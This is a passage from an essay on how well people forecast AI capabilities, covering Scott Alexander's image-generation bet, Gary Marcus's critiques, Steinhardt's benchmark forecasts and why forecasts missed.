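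The order in which abilities appear also has little to do with how hard they seem to people. GPT-3 needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to translate well between many pairs of languages. ChatGPT could write essays but couldn't read Morse code. When a forum thread asked for the least impressive thing GPT-4 would fail to do, nostalgebraist nearly answered "Morse code", then realised there was no reason to expect that ability to appear above GPT-4's scale rather than below it.

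This is a strong argument against forecasting from intuitions about difficulty, and results in vision support it. VLMs that do well on university exam questions still lose track of a line when it is tangled with others. It is a weaker argument against forecasting from data, because statistical methods have since predicted some arithmetic abilities once weaker models showed slight signs of them.

Nostalgebraist did make one forecast, that GPT-4 would not be very useful. Businesses would buy it for roughly the same work as GPT-3, in roughly the same amounts, for at least a year. OpenAI was projecting dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024, and Nostalgebraist wrote that either this projection or the forecast would come true. Revenue grew dramatically, so the forecast was wrong.

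### Five pictures and a hundred dollars

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, new in 2022, could draw a red sphere and a blue cube but often failed to put the sphere on the cube. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that a slightly better language model would probably solve most such problems, and that he expected them to go away within a few months. A commenter called Vitor thought they showed the lack of any internal model of the world, and that solving them might be as hard as building general intelligence. In June 2022 they bet $100 on it. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the five prompts, which asked for:

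1. a woman in a library, in the style of stained glass, while a raven perched on her shoulder holds a key in its mouth
2. an oil painting in which a man looks at a cat in a top hat, inside a factory
3. digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
4. a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
5. pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

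On 1 June 2025, the best image generator available would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

Alexander declared victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had run the prompts through its image generator Imagen, replacing the people with robots because Imagen would not generate people. He counted the cat, llama and basketball pictures as correct. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, then had ten raters check the pictures. Nine accepted one of the cat pictures. They split evenly on the best llama picture, in which the bell looked to some like a globe. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer, and Alexander agreed to wait.

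| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | 5 of 5 |

Other people also forecast the outcome of the bet. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 90%. Alexander cites a 62% chance from prediction markets. In January 2024, Surge AI judged that no model had won and that the closest was one prompt short.

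The pass rule helps explain why sensible people predicted the wrong date. Suppose each prompt has five details, and a generator gets each one right independently with the same probability.

| Chance that a detail is right | One picture fully right | At least one of ten fully right | Wins the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 3% | 27% | 13% |
| 60% | 8% | 55% | 60% |
| 70% | 17% | 84% | 97% |

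Under this rule, a generator that improves steadily from 40% to 70% goes from almost certainly losing the bet to almost certainly winning it. Two forecasters whose estimates of the generator differ by only ten points can therefore predict opposite outcomes. Allowing ten attempts also makes it easier to succeed by luck. Alexander came to think that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which got some prompts right by coincidence, whereas GPT-4o drew all five correctly on the first try.

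The result shows that these pictures did not need an entirely new paradigm. It is weaker evidence that scale solved the problem, because the models' designs changed as well as their sizes. A reader commenting on Marcus (2022) pointed out one such change in September 2022. DALL-E learned to match captions with pictures, a task in which a model can do well while ignoring word order, but Imagen processed its prompts with a language model trained on ordinary text. Alexander claimed early on that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough, but the bet's outcome doesn't show how much each contributed.

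### The sceptics' record

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (July 2025), Gary Marcus, the psychologist who criticised ChatGPT's bicycle diagram, accepted that Alexander had won but not that image generators had mastered composition. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Three more attempts produced similar errors.

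Marcus also objected that developers could have trained on the bet's prompts, which had been public for three years. That is possible, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because in his own tests GPT-4o correctly drew a new scene of the same kind, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

Alexander and Marcus disagree about less than the titles of their posts suggest. Alexander reports that GPT-4o failed a harder prompt, in which a fox wears lipstick, holds a basketball, reads a newspaper and carries a raven with a key. He attributes this to something like limited working memory and expects planning to fix it. Marcus attributes the failures to limitations inherent in language models, and predicts that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, a year from now.

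Marcus (2022) also made seven predictions about GPT-4 before its release, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. They included confident falsehoods, unreliable reasoning about the physical world and foolish errors that nobody could fully predict. Marcus (2025) judged that the first six had largely held for every model released in 2024, and that the seventh, a long-range claim about the limits of scaling, was still pending. This was his own assessment of his predictions, but GPT-4 did make up facts and fail unpredictably. However, the predictions were about persistent faults rather than new abilities. He assumed from rumours that GPT-4 would have essentially the same architecture as GPT-3, and none of the seven predictions mentions images.

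### Steinhardt's extrapolations

In *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, distinguishes two ways to forecast AI progress. In a zeroth-order forecast, someone takes today's best system and adds whatever improvement feels reasonable. In a first-order forecast, they extend the measured rate of improvement, then adjust for reasons it might speed up or slow down. He argues that zeroth-order forecasts will underestimate progress in a fast-moving field.

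In 2021 he had commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score that any model would reach by 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
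| CIFAR-10 (small photographs altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters were much closer on the two vision tests than on the two text tests. Both vision tests measured recognition tasks on which vision models already scored well, so this isn't evidence that visual abilities are easy to foresee. Forecasts can miss by far more on a test that models have barely begun to pass, as with MATH in 2021.

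Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts in July 2022 for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and MMLU reached 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt, while Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. Steinhardt notes that two results are a small sample.

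He also checked his reasoning. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as a larger model and better step-by-step prompting, and estimated the gain from each. Most of these improvements happened, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too. A forecaster can make such estimates for a benchmark with past scores and known methods for raising them, but sketching for a particular viewer has neither.

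Forecasts of broader milestones were less accurate. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes a survey of machine-learning experts a few months before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The experts expected AI to take years to write a school history essay or to answer factual questions better than an expert, but models did both within months. Experts surveyed in 2016 were reasonably well calibrated overall, but language progressed faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

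### Where the errors came from

Forecasts that assume more of the same fail when a model has a new kind of input or design, as happened with GPT-4's images. Still, language-only scaling laws gave some reason to expect that developers would use data other than text. The person who started the thread about GPT-4's least impressive failure estimated that only about 3.2 trillion tokens of text were available. At the best ratio of text to model size, that is enough to train a model about the size of GPT-3, so a bigger GPT-4 would have to learn from something besides text. Steinhardt argued in 2023 that developers short of text would turn to other data, perhaps including molecular structures and astronomical images. This reasoning suggests when developers will add images, but not what their models will then be able to do.

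Many of the failures on pictures happen because the content is rare in training data. Three-headed bears and bicycles without wheels seldom appear online, and CLIP is also less accurate on rare concepts. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) trace poor composition partly to a near-total absence of explicit negations in training data, which would make "no wheels" hard to learn. They also blame attention, which they consider unsuited to discrete logic, and conclude that simple scaling can't close the gap. The data problem is easier to act on, because developers can write captions that mention what is missing. Better captions could therefore fix the failures even if simple scaling can't.

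Training a model for a specific task can raise its scores much faster than earlier trends suggest. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reported a best score of about 7%. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that the paper predicted progress would require better algorithms as well as more scale. Google's Minerva reached 50% the next year, after further training on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Steinhardt counts a gain of 18 points the year after that, and attributes about 8 of them to training on step-by-step solutions. The paper was therefore right that scale alone would bring slow progress, but anyone who used its trend to forecast scores would have guessed far too low. Forecasts of how well models draw pelicans in code face the same problem, because at least one developer trained its models on such drawings.

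Researchers did not foresee some abilities because nobody had thought to test for them. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) describes a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that generates images. It produced a picture piece by piece from the top left, so a user could supply the upper part and have the model fill in the rest. OpenAI found that with the right prompt the model could transform the supplied picture, and wrote, "We did not anticipate that this capability would emerge". In one example, the model received a photograph of a cat and drew the same cat below it as a sketch.

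Visual simplification's own developers found it by accident, and CLIP's response to a red circle came to light in much the same way. None of the dated forecasts discussed here mentions simplifying a picture or emphasising part of one. The closest is an answer in the forum thread, whose writer was about 85% sure that GPT-4 would be unable to identify a figure or letter drawn in text characters.

Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a forecast failed. Alexander's prompts look precise, but Surge AI's raters disagreed about whether a bell on the llama's rump was a bell on its tail, and about whether the cat or the robot should wear the top hat. Marcus's predictions depend on words such as "reliable", for which he gave no threshold. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability was easier to check because it specified a test and a pass rate. A forecast that models will learn to simplify pictures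 would need to be as specific, for instance by predicting that half of human viewers will name the object in a drawing of at most six strokes.
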